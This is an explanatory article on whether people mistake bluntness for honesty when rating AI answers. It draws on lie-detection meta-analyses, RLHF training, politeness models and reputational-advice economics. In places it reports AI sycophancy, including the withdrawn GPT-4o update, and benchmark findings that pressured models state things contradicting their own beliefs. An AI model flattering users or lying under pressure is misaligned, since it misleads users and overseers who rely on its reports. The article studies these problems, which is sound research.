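# Bluntness as a perceived sign of truthfulness in human judgments of AI

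## What does it mean to read bluntness as honesty?

Bluntness is stating a judgment, usually an unwelcome one, without softening it. English speakers associate it with honesty, as in the stock phrase "brutally honest" and the word "honestly" that often comes just before a complaint. This association matters for artificial intelligence because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters mistake bluntness for truthfulness, training could produce models that sound candid but are no more accurate than before.

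Suppose a founder plans to run a bicycle-repair van, with 20 repairs a week at $60 each, running costs of $900 a week and a parking permit at $400 a month. Two AI models review the plan. According to the first review, the plan looks workable, but a profit of about $200 a week is thin and the founder may want to test demand in winter. According to the second, the plan is a fantasy that will lose $100 every week, and the founder should drop it. The first review is right, and the second is wrong because it counts the monthly permit fee as a weekly one. A rater (a person who compares or scores AI answers) reads both without checking the arithmetic and calls the second review "more honest".

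### The parts of bluntness

The scathing review differs from the mild one in being direct (its verdict is explicit), negative (its content is unfavourable) and confident (it uses "will" where the mild review has "may"). These properties often occur together, but they are easy to separate. "The plan works, go ahead" is direct and favourable. "One might wonder whether the permit leaves much room for profit" is negative and indirect. "I think this loses money, but I may have misread the permit fee" is direct and negative without much confidence. Harshness is a separate property. A harsh verdict is more unfavourable than the facts warrant, and a reviewer can deliver one in the gentlest wording.

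Research on workplace conflict makes a similar distinction. In an article for the Darden School of Business, Kristin Behfar separates the directness of opposition from its intensity, or how forcefully a person conveys it. Openly debating a budget is direct and low in intensity, while backstabbing is indirect and intense. *Conflict Expression Tendencies in Workgroups* presents a questionnaire based on these two dimensions, with four scales (Argue, Debate, Subvert and Disguise), and reports six studies supporting it.

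A listener would have a different reason for trusting each part of bluntness. Direct speech makes it harder to be evasive, a speaker who criticizes risks losing goodwill, and confidence suggests knowledge. Any of these reasons could hold while the others fail, so each part needs its own evidence. An experiment that compares a curt, critical, self-assured speaker with a gentle one cannot show which difference affected the audience's judgment.

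### What "more honest" can mean

The rater's phrase is ambiguous too. It may mean that the second model gave its real assessment (sincerity), that the assessment is correct (accuracy), that the model understands small businesses (competence), or that it was not trying to please the founder (lack of bias). Persuasion researchers distinguish most of these meanings. *Test of vaccine endorsement by political in versus out group sources* divides a source's credibility into trustworthiness, expertise and lack of bias. Accuracy is not on that list because it is a property of the statement rather than the speaker, and even an unbiased expert can misread a permit fee.

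Sincerity means saying what one believes, so a sincere statement can be false. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) give the honest mistake as a simple example in *Honesty and Its Limits*. They also borrow an example of a true statement that misleads. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. Her reply is true and she believes it, but it misleads John because she went on a date with her ex-boyfriend the night before. A reviewer could mislead the founder in the same way by listing real defects and leaving out every strength.

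The same authors reject the view that honesty is essentially uninhibited openness, so that choosing one's words carefully is already a step towards deceit. This view may explain much of the trust in blunt people. But some people lie brazenly, without trying to hide it, and a speaker can choose words carefully to make them more useful to the listener, which is no abuse of trust. On this account, the mild reviewer's tact counts neither for nor against its honesty.

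It is also difficult to say what an AI model believes. As a working definition, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They then pressure the model to assert something else. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that greater accuracy can accompany less honesty.

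Researchers could apply this procedure to the repair van by asking the second model several times, in neutral terms, whether the van covers its costs. If it keeps answering no, the scathing review was sincere but false. If it answers yes, the review contradicted the model's own assessment. A reader could not tell these cases apart from the review's tone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between dishonesty and incompetence, and adds that "honesty" has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

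### Cue validity and cue use

Psychologists have a way of putting numbers on this kind of inference. In the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952, a judge cannot observe the quality of interest directly and has to infer it from visible features, or cues. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, applied the model to lie detection by pooling the results of earlier studies. Each cue gets two figures. Cue validity is the correlation between the cue and the quality itself. Cue use is the correlation between the cue and people's judgments of that quality. (An equation built on the model then breaks down how accurate the judges are overall.)

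Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 AI reviews of business plans and scores each for bluntness. Accountants check whether each verdict is correct, and raters score how accurate each review seems. The correlation between bluntness and correct verdicts measures the validity of bluntness as a cue to accuracy, and the correlation between bluntness and the raters' scores measures how much the raters use that cue.

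Bluntness could mislead the raters because blunt reviews are right no more often than mild ones, in which case giving bluntness any weight only adds error. It could also be a valid cue that the raters weigh too heavily. Suppose bluntness correlates at 0.1 with being right and at 0.4 with seeming right. A rater with no other information should then lean slightly towards the blunt review, but not so far that checking its sums no longer seems worthwhile.

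Both patterns appear in lie detection. In the studies that Hartwig and Bond pooled, observers tended to believe speakers who seemed competent. Apparent competence correlated at −0.59 with being judged a liar but at −0.02 with actual lying, although the second figure rests on only three studies with 90 speakers. Detail is a real sign of truth, but people give it too much weight. It correlated at −0.20 with actual lying and −0.37 with judged lying. Observers also responded differently to different parts of bluntness. They tended to believe speakers who sounded direct (−0.44 with judged lying), while negative statements hardly affected their judgments (0.05).

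Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that the cues themselves are weak. If bluntness follows this pattern, it is more likely to be a weak sign of honesty that people overweight than no sign at all. But these studies are about lying, so they concern how well a cue tracks sincerity, which doesn't show how well it tracks accuracy. A sincere statement can still be wrong, as may have happened when the model misread the permit fee.

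The rater's own explanation doesn't reveal which cue shaped the judgment either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied the lens model to 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 language models. Beforehand, the participants rated the importance of an AI being factual and informative at an average of 89 out of 100. Yet their ratings of the answers correlated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, as with text measures meant to capture the surveyed qualities. People who explain a choice may describe their impression faithfully without knowing what produced it. "More honest" is therefore evidence of how the scathing review struck the rater, but it would take an experiment to show whether the bluntness, the length or the layout caused that impression.

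### From a rating to a trained model

The rater's choice matters beyond the one comparison because developers use such choices to train language models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this method as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models, so nobody has to write a formula for a good answer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the steps. A language model generates two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Many such choices form the preference data. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores each answer, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. A standard formula links the gap in scores to the probability of being chosen. Finally, developers adjust the language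 model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

For the repair van, the record consists of the founder's request, the two reviews and the rater's choice of the second, with no note about the permit fee. One such record does little harm, but if thousands of raters choose the same way, the reward model will tend to score scathing wording above mild wording, even on plans no rater has seen, and the language model will shift towards whatever scores well. Raters who redo the sums push the scores in the opposite direction.

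Flattery has so far been the best-known failure of training on approval. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of its own judgment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) says a popular definition in the field is giving answers that align with the user's beliefs over truthful ones. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described the update as noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and according to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of OpenAI's primary reward signal.

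Bluntness is not a reliable sign that a model isn't being sycophantic, because criticism can be a way of agreeing with the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran a published test in which a model comments on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. When the user added "I really dislike" the work, feedback from an ordinary model with no special instructions became more negative in about 98% of the comparisons that were not ties. A founder who says the van is probably a stupid idea may get a scathing review for that reason alone.

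The other finding is that softening a criticism can leave its verdict intact. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments from an online forum that told people they had behaved badly, and had a language model rewrite them to be more receptive, meaning that they engaged with the other person's view without giving up the commenter's own. The verdict survived in 97.9% of cases, but common automated measures of "social" sycophancy, which look for things like validation and indirect wording, scored the rewrites as more sycophantic. Anyone who relies on such a measure will credit a blunt model with independence it may not have. Experts also disagree about whether softened feedback is sycophantic. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts and found them divided on this question, although 94.3% considered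 sycophancy a significant problem.

### Two claims to test

The worry about bluntness consists of two claims. The first is that people read bluntness as honesty, so they judge the same content to be more sincere, more accurate or less biased when it is worded bluntly than when it is worded mildly. The second is that raters therefore reward bluntness over accuracy, preferring scathing wrong answers to mild correct ones often enough to shape a reward model. The second claim requires much more, because a rater can find a review honest and still choose another that is more useful or less unpleasant, and a rater who checks the answers for errors may stop relying on tone.

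There are early reasons to doubt both. If people saw honesty mainly in criticism, they should rarely call a flattering AI objective. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 7% of participants who had used a sycophantic AI mentioned objectivity when they wrote about it, compared with 8% of those who had used a non-sycophantic one. The difference was not statistically significant. Spontaneous remarks are a crude measure, since most participants in both groups never mentioned objectivity, but the result gives no sign that users reserve the word "objective" for a model that disagrees with them.

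In work relevant to the claim about rewards, Naveed and Fain gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. On neutral knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and they trusted it less than the baseline (3.7 against 4.3 on a five-point scale).

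This result is the opposite of what we would expect if people liked blunt truth-telling, but it doesn't refute that idea. The instructions changed both how much the model agreed and its tone, so either or both could explain the low ratings. The participants were also defending their own opinions, whereas the rater judging the repair-van plan has no stake in it and may be more receptive to a scathing verdict.

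## When is criticism good evidence that the speaker is honest?

A founder can be reasonable to trust the scathing review of the repair van more than the mild one. A reviewer with no regard for the truth will usually find it easier to encourage than to criticize, because people like good news and tend to like whoever brings it. If flatterers rarely criticize, most of the criticism a founder hears comes from people who mean it. More generally, a remark is evidence of honesty to the extent that honest speakers make it more often than dishonest ones. But the owner of a rival repair shop has a reason to criticize the plan whatever its merits, so the founder learns almost nothing when the owner says the van will fail.

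### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that is likely to harm the speaker's own interests. If a van dealer advises the founder not to buy a van, the dealer loses a sale, so the most likely explanation is that the dealer really thinks the purchase is unwise.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken that tested whether listeners reason this way. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Major changes would put the company at financial risk, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environmental option. The audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism, and the lawyer had past ties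 to either industrial or environmental interests.

The two pieces of background gave participants different reasons to doubt the speech. A candidate who tells environmentalists what they want to hear may be hiding a different opinion, which Wood calls a reporting bias. Participants judged this candidate insincere and found the speech unpersuasive. A candidate with a long history in the environmental movement may have a one-sided picture of the facts, which is a knowledge bias. Participants judged this candidate sincere but still gave the speech less weight than the same speech from someone with industrial ties.

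A statement against interest therefore removes a reason to doubt the speaker's sincerity, but it is not evidence that the speaker knows the subject. Listeners can infer sincerity from it only if they know what the speaker stands to lose. The experimenters supplied that information and described the dispute so that participants started out neutral. Wood expected the effect to fail when a speaker takes an extreme position that the listener strongly opposes, because the listener will then attribute the statement to bias, whatever the speaker's background. Wood also notes that earlier studies did not always find the predicted effect, perhaps because some never established what listeners expected the speaker to say.

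### Trading information against kindness

Most critics risk no votes or sales, only some goodwill. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model of this more ordinary case. Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts, and she can reply that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing. She tends to choose the reply with the highest total utility:

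total utility = *a* × information + *b* × kindness + *c* × self-presentation − cost of a longer reply

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* show how much Ann cares about each goal. Information is the logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to Ann's true rating after hearing her reply. Kindness is the average rating Bob would infer from the reply, since he would rather have written a three-heart poem. Self-presentation depends on how likely Bob then thinks it is that Ann has the mix of honesty and kindness she wants him to see.

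Bob infers Ann's opinion and motives from her reply. If she calls the poem "amazing," he can't be sure whether it is excellent or she is sparing his feelings. Kindness can't explain "terrible," however, so the poem is probably bad and Ann probably wasn't trying to be nice. In this model, it is reasonable to trust blunt criticism because most people would have softened it.

In *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), 35 people guessed a speaker's real opinion from a one-word verdict. When they knew the speaker wanted to be nice, they discounted praise but took "bad" at face value. Another 45 people saw both the verdict and the speaker's real opinion, and rated how likely it was that the speaker was trying to be honest. Their ratings were highest when the two matched. They judged a truthful "amazing" to be honest and nice, and a truthful "terrible" to be honest and not especially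 mean. This suggests that listeners treat negative words as a sign of honesty only when they can't compare them with the speaker's real opinion.

But Ann can exploit Bob's reasoning. If she mainly wants to look honest, her best reply in the model is a direct, negative one, because Bob can't attribute it to kindness. A speaker who wants to appear informative should therefore be more negative than one who is simply being informative. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a group could become overly critical as its members try to look informative.

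Their experiment supports the model overall but not this prediction. The 202 participants chose Ann's reply in each of 12 scenarios, knowing whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the poem was bad and Ann had both goals, they favoured indirect replies such as "it wasn't terrible". The full model accounted for 97% of the variance in their choices and was at least 50,000 times better supported by the data than the next-best version. But nobody asked the participants to make Ann look honest. The weights fitted to their choices also give little sign of runaway criticism. Even when Ann's only stated goal was to inform, participants chose as if she wanted to seem about equally informative and kind.

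### How performers change the odds

Flatterers who sometimes criticize could weaken the evidence that criticism provides. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all business plans are flawed. Sincere advisers criticize 90% of the flawed plans and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Flatterers criticize 10% of all plans, whether flawed or sound. The two kinds of adviser are equally common, and the founder can't tell them apart.

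In 1,000 consultations, the 500 sincere advisers criticize 225 flawed plans and 25 sound ones, while the 500 flatterers criticize 25 flawed plans and 25 sound ones. Sincere advisers therefore make 250 of the 300 criticisms, so a founder who hears criticism should raise the probability that the adviser is sincere from 50% to 83%. Flawed plans also account for 250 of the 300 criticisms, so the probability of a flaw rises to 83% as well. Praise lowers the probability of sincerity to 36%.

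Now suppose that some advisers notice how much founders trust critics and start criticizing 90% of plans, regardless of quality. These performers make up 40% of advisers. Another 40% are sincere, and 20% are flatterers.

| Adviser | Consultations | Flawed plans criticized | Sound plans criticized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 400 | 180 | 20 |
| Flatterer | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Performer | 400 | 180 | 180 |
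| Total | 1,000 | 370 | 210 |

Only 200 of the 580 criticisms now come from sincere advisers. Hearing criticism lowers the probability that an adviser is sincere from 40% to about 34%, while hearing praise raises it to 48%. The founder would therefore be wrong to keep treating harsh words as a sign of honesty.

Sincere advisers criticize half of all plans, so criticism is evidence of sincerity only if the other advisers criticize less than half on average. At these rates, that is true only when flatterers outnumber performers. If the two groups are equal in size, criticism is not evidence for or against sincerity.

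The criticism is still some evidence that the plan is flawed. Of the 580 criticisms, 370 concern flawed plans, so the probability of a flaw is 64%. This is well below the earlier 83% but above the founder's initial 50%, because the sincere advisers still pick out flaws. The founder should take the criticism somewhat seriously but trust the critic slightly less.

A criticism can also be probably sincere but probably mistaken. If sincere advisers and flatterers are again equally common but only 10% of plans are flawed, 1,000 consultations produce 140 criticisms. Sincere advisers make 90 of them (64%), but only 50 of the 140 (36%) concern flawed plans. The founder would be right to think the critic sincere but wrong to conclude that the plan is probably bad. Because so many plans are sound, even a low rate of false alarms produces more mistaken criticisms than correct ones.

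### Why contrary advice can pay

How many people criticise in order to seem honest depends on whether they gain from it. Economists have studied this with models of advisers who care about their reputations. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the adviser worries about looking biased. One of the paper's examples is a journal editor who asks a referee for advice on a submission but suspects that the referee may have an ideological or other bias in its favour.

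In the model, the paper is either good or bad, with equal probability. The referee's private impression of it is right more often than not, but never certain to be. An unbiased referee wants what the editor wants, while a biased one always wants a more favourable decision. The referee can make the report without effort or expense, and the editor can neither verify the referee's impression nor promise a reward for accuracy. After the decision, the editor learns the paper's true quality and revises the referee's reputation, and the two repeat the process with another paper.

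Suppose an editor thinks a referee is 50% likely to be unbiased. Unbiased referees judge papers correctly 75% of the time and report their judgment truthfully, while biased ones always recommend the paper. If the referee recommends a paper that proves to be good, the editor's estimate falls to 43%, because biased referees recommend good papers more often than unbiased ones do. If the recommended paper proves to be bad, the estimate falls to 20%. But only an unbiased referee would criticize the paper, so criticism raises the estimate to 100%, even if the paper later turns out to be excellent.

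These exact figures depend on biased referees never criticizing, but Morris proves that whenever the reports carry any information, criticism improves the referee's reputation and praise damages it, whether or not the report proves correct. An unbiased referee who likes a paper therefore has a reason to criticize it, even if they care about their reputation only because they want the editor to listen next time.

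If future papers matter enough compared with the present one, the reports carry no information. When unbiased referees criticize good papers to protect their reputations, the editor learns less from criticism and reacts to it less. A false report then does less harm to the current decision, so referees are even more tempted to write one.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the editor is equally worried about referees biased against the paper, referees can still report truthfully, at least when a report can only be favourable or unfavourable. They can also do so if they know the paper's quality for certain and care enough about later decisions. A referee who values telling the truth for its own sake has a better chance of being distinguished from biased ones. If the editor fears only hostile rivals, the argument reverses and praise becomes the safe choice. In Morris's model,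 then, advisers have a reason to criticise for show only when their audience is mainly worried about flattery or favouritism.

The opposite choice, saying the suspicious thing despite the damage to one's reputation, is not a sure sign of honesty either, as Chen and Ishida (2014) show in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*. They add a third round of advice and a third type of expert, who always tells the truth, and they assume that experts know the facts for certain. A biased expert may then tell the truth early on to pass for an honest one. An unbiased expert can sometimes stand apart from the biased ones by lying in the suspicious direction, which for the referee would mean praising a paper known to be bad. Chen and Ishida find that this can never happen in a two-round model, so it requires a longer relationship in which reputation has more than one dimension.

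Advisers may also want to look clever rather than unbiased. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) consider an expert who reports after another expert. In earlier models, the second expert tends to agree with the first, a pattern known as herding. Effinger and Polborn assume instead that an expert is most valuable as the only smart one available, and that experts don't know whether they are smart. If being the only smart one is valuable enough, the second expert has less reason to agree. Their working paper, *I Say Hello, and You Say Goodbye*, describes an equilibrium in which the second expert always contradicts the first.

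Such an expert will call the plan hopeless if the mild reviewer of the repair van reports first, and defend it if the scathing reviewer does. Either way, the founder learns nothing new about the van, because the second opinion follows entirely from the first. The expert has an incentive to contradict, which sounds like bluntness only when the prevailing opinion is kind. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* reports a related result, that decision makers concerned about their careers contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often.

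All these papers derive what a calculating adviser would do under stated conditions. They show that an adviser can benefit from performed candor, but they can't show how common such candor is.

### When the critic is an AI

The usual reason to trust a human critic is that the critic had something to lose by speaking. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, which doesn't lose a friend, sale or vote when it calls a business plan a fantasy. Its harsh wording also doesn't reveal an absence of kindness the way Ann's "terrible" does, because developers and users can set the balance between tact and candor in advance.

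That balance varies between models. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave language models the task about Ann and Bob, with and without a stated goal. Without one, GPT-4o made almost the same choices as when it was told to be informative (a rank correlation of 0.99). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's default choices were closest to those it made when told to be both informative and kind (0.80). Models also sometimes softened bad news when told only to inform. These are older models, but the differences show why a reader can't infer much from one harsh answer without knowing how the model usually answers. A founder who has asked for brutal honesty can infer even less, since the request may explain the harshness.

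Criticism from an AI can still be useful. The risk of criticizing someone matters because it discourages people from doing so without good reason, but a critic can be selective without facing any risk. A spellchecker faces no penalty for marking a word as wrong, yet its marks are useful because it rarely marks correct words.

Selectivity is also what a prompt can destroy. Suppose that a model normally criticizes 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If half of all plans are flawed, its criticism makes a flaw 86% likely. Suppose that, when told to be brutal, it criticizes 95% of flawed plans and 70% of sound ones. It now catches more flaws, but each criticism makes a flaw only 58% likely. (If the prompt changes the wording and leaves every verdict as it was, the harsher words add no information.)

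A reader who doesn't know about the change will draw the wrong conclusion even if they reason correctly. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a similar point about flattery in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If an AI picks examples to fit a perfectly rational person's guess, but the person believes it picks them independently, the person grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth. A founder makes the same kind of mistake by applying the 83% from a world without performers to a critic from a world full of them.

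Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which people tried to work out a rule for number sequences, starting from 2-4-6. (The rule was that all the numbers are even.) Of those who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule. The figure was 14.1% when the AI was instructed to choose sequences that contradicted the person's guess, and 29.5% when it drew sequences from a random list, regardless of the guess. Contradicting people's guesses therefore helped somewhat, but the most useful evidence was chosen independently of what they thought.

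A chatbot has nothing to lose by criticizing users, but its developer may lose customers, which gives the developer a reason to prefer flattery. But after episodes such as the withdrawn GPT-4o update, many users suspect chatbots of flattering them. This puts the developer in much the same position as Morris's referee, whose audience fears a bias in one known direction. The developer could then gain trust by making a model harsher, whether or not its verdicts improved. This is only an analogy, and it would fail if users tested the verdicts and chose models on that basis.

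In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that people treat words as less revealing when AI helped produce them. Across two experiments, 399 participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John and then read a message from him. Some participants also saw a label indicating that John had written parts of the message with the help of AI.

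In the first experiment, John either apologized or blamed the participant after an event went badly. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message. Khadpe and colleagues divided the warm-person rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help distinguish warm people from cold ones. Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With it, both scored 0.50. Only the change for the apology was statistically significant.

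The second experiment added messages of thanks and bragging, and asked participants to rate John's warmth on a seven-point scale.

| Message | Warmth without AI label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologized. If people simply disliked the use of AI, he should also have seemed colder when he bragged or blamed, but he didn't. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes both friendly and unfriendly messages weaker evidence about their sender. The results strongly support this for friendly messages, but for unfriendly ones the differences, though in the predicted direction, were small and could be due to chance.

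When asked why John had used AI, participants mostly said he needed help finding the right words, and few blamed his character. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people read effort as a sign of real feeling, so a message that took less effort reveals less. By this reasoning, a scathing email should reveal less about the sender if they wrote it with a chatbot than if they wrote it alone.

The experiments don't show how people read criticism from the chatbot itself, because John is a person with feelings towards the recipient, and the label only obscures those feelings. They also don't show whether the label made John's blame seem less sincere, because the warmth scale combined trustworthiness with seven other traits.

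## Do blunt people look honest in lie-detection studies?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how people decide whether a speaker is lying. In most of them, volunteers tell the truth or lie on camera, and observers watch the recordings and try to pick out the liars. The researchers know who lied, so they can check whether observers believed the right people. The results only partly support the idea that bluntness looks honest, because observers tend to believe friendly people as well as those who sound direct and certain.

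### How often people are right

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports, in which 24,483 observers judged 4,435 speakers. On average, observers classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best result for any group was 73% and the worst was 31%. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements by 16 strangers, and each statement lasted less than a minute.

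Observers tended to believe what they heard, recognizing 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. If they heard 100 truths and 100 lies from strangers, they would believe 61 of the truths and 53 of the lies. Only 54% of the statements they believed would be true, which is barely better than chance.

People do have some ability to detect lies, though. Bond and DePaulo put the correlation between judgments and actual lying at about 0.21, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists have summarized in this way. But it is far too weak to rely on when judging a single speaker. People who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else.

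### Why accuracy is so low

Observers could be failing because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give them few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations with an equation from the lens model:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

Accuracy here means the correlation between observers' judgments and who actually lied. Researchers score speakers on a set of cues, such as detail and hesitation, and fit the formula that best predicts from those scores who lied. The predictability of lying is the correlation between this formula's predictions and who actually lied. Researchers then fit a second formula, using the same cues, to predict whom the observers will call liars. The predictability of judgments is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the observers' actual judgments. The match is the correlation between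 the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when observers weight the cues much as the first formula does.

The pooled studies gave these values:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy is low mainly because lying is hard to predict (0.36). Even a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In studies of other kinds of judgment, the average predictability of what people are judging is 0.80. If lying were that predictable and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to 0.47.

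Hartwig and Bond calculated the match from the other three figures, which came from different sets of studies, rather than measuring it directly. This works only if the errors of the two formulas are unrelated. If the errors are as strongly related as they usually are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still about as good as the average of 0.80 for other kinds of judgment. A comparison within studies also supports their conclusion. In 25 samples of speakers, researchers had measured how each cue related both to lying and to observers' judgments. Cues that were more strongly related to lying also tended to be more strongly related to the judgments (a correlation of 0.72).

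This may explain why training people to spot liars has helped so little. In one experiment, lessons in made-up cues improved people's performance slightly, and so did lessons in real ones. Hartwig and Bond recommend asking questions that liars and truth tellers will answer differently. They describe a mock theft in which everyone handled a briefcase and the liars also stole a wallet from it. When interviewers first revealed that they had found fingerprints, both groups gave plausible explanations, and observers couldn't tell who was lying. When interviewers instead asked whether the person had touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, liars often denied it.

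The founder with the repair van could similarly ask each reviewer what the parking permit costs per week. The scathing reviewer's answer would reveal its mistake, whatever its tone.

### Which parts of bluntness look honest

Hartwig and Bond gathered results on 66 cues from 153 samples of speakers to find out which speakers look dishonest. The table shows the cues most relevant to bluntness. A negative number in the middle column means observers tended to believe speakers who showed more of the cue. A negative number in the right-hand column means speakers who showed more of the cue tended to be truthful.

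| Cue | Correlation with judgments of lying | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Impression of directness | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Uncertain voice | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Cooperativeness | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Friendliness | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Ingratiation | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| Negative statements | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column comes from *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), which combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had little or no link to lying.

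Directness is the part of bluntness best supported as a sign of honesty. It has one of the stronger effects on whether observers believe a speaker, and truthful speakers do sound more direct than liars, though the difference is modest.

However, the cue, which Hartwig and Bond call "vocal immediacy", is the impression of directness a speaker gives, which is narrower than stating a point explicitly. They list word choice separately as "verbal immediacy", with the active voice and the present tense as examples. Only two samples tested how verbal immediacy affected observers, and its correlation with judgments of lying was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. So there is good evidence that observers believe people who sound direct, but almost none that direct wording leads observers to believe them.

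Certainty affects observers about as much as directness does, but it is a poorer guide. An uncertain voice correlates at 0.43 with judgments of lying and at only 0.14 with actual lying. Truthful people can sound unsure because they are nervous or because their memory is patchy. (Studies of advisers ask a different question about confidence, which is whether it reflects knowledge.)

Negative remarks have no clear effect on how much observers trust a speaker. The estimate, from nine samples with 496 speakers, is 0.05, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16, a small gain in trust, to 0.26, a moderate loss. If observers treated negative remarks as a strong sign of honesty, the effect should have appeared in these studies.

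Observers wouldn't have gained from treating negativity that way, because liars made slightly more negative statements than truth tellers. DePaulo and colleagues also report that liars make a more negative impression overall. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) used a word-counting program to compare true and false statements from five samples, and found that liars used more words for negative emotions. When everyone was discussing the same topic, the program classified 67% of speakers correctly, so word choice holds some information about lying. But if liars sound negative because lying makes them uncomfortable, we can infer little from this about a critic whose negative words describe a business plan.

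Friendliness and cooperativeness make people look honest. Even ingratiating speakers, who try to make others like them, gained trust, although they were no more truthful than anyone else. That result comes from only two samples with 133 speakers, so it needs confirmation, but it is some evidence against the idea that people quickly see through flattery.

Friendly speakers may be rated as more honest partly because of how researchers asked the question. Hartwig and Bond counted ratings of a speaker's honesty or trustworthiness as judgments of lying, and 60 of the 153 samples used such ratings. A person may call a pleasant stranger trustworthy without judging whether a particular statement is true.

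The table doesn't show how honest people seem when they are both direct and unfriendly, as many blunt people are. Each figure describes one cue on its own, and the figures can't just be added because the cues overlap. As a rough illustration, suppose that directness and friendliness are unrelated and that their effects add. A speaker who is one standard deviation more direct than average (more direct than about five people in six) and one standard deviation less friendly would then seem more honest by 0.44 − 0.35 = 0.09 standard deviations. If directness and friendliness correlate at 0.3, the gain is 0.13. In both cases, being unfriendly cancels most of what the speaker gains by being direct.

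Blunt speakers may lose credibility if they seem indifferent. Observers tended to disbelieve speakers who appeared indifferent (0.42), and they had some reason to, since liars also appeared more indifferent in the two studies that measured it (0.45).

### Do observers overreact?

Most cues correlate more strongly with judgments of lying than with actual lying. Across the 57 cues for which Hartwig and Bond had both correlations, the average strength was 0.25 for judgments and 0.09 for actual lying. They infer that people overestimate how revealing the cues are.

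However, part of the gap would appear even if observers guessed as well as they could. If an observer has only one weak cue and always follows it, their judgments will correlate almost perfectly with the cue, yet may still be the best guesses available. Relying on the cue that heavily becomes a mistake when it makes the observer too sure or leads them to ignore better evidence. Someone watching a stranger for 50 seconds has little evidence that is better than the cue.

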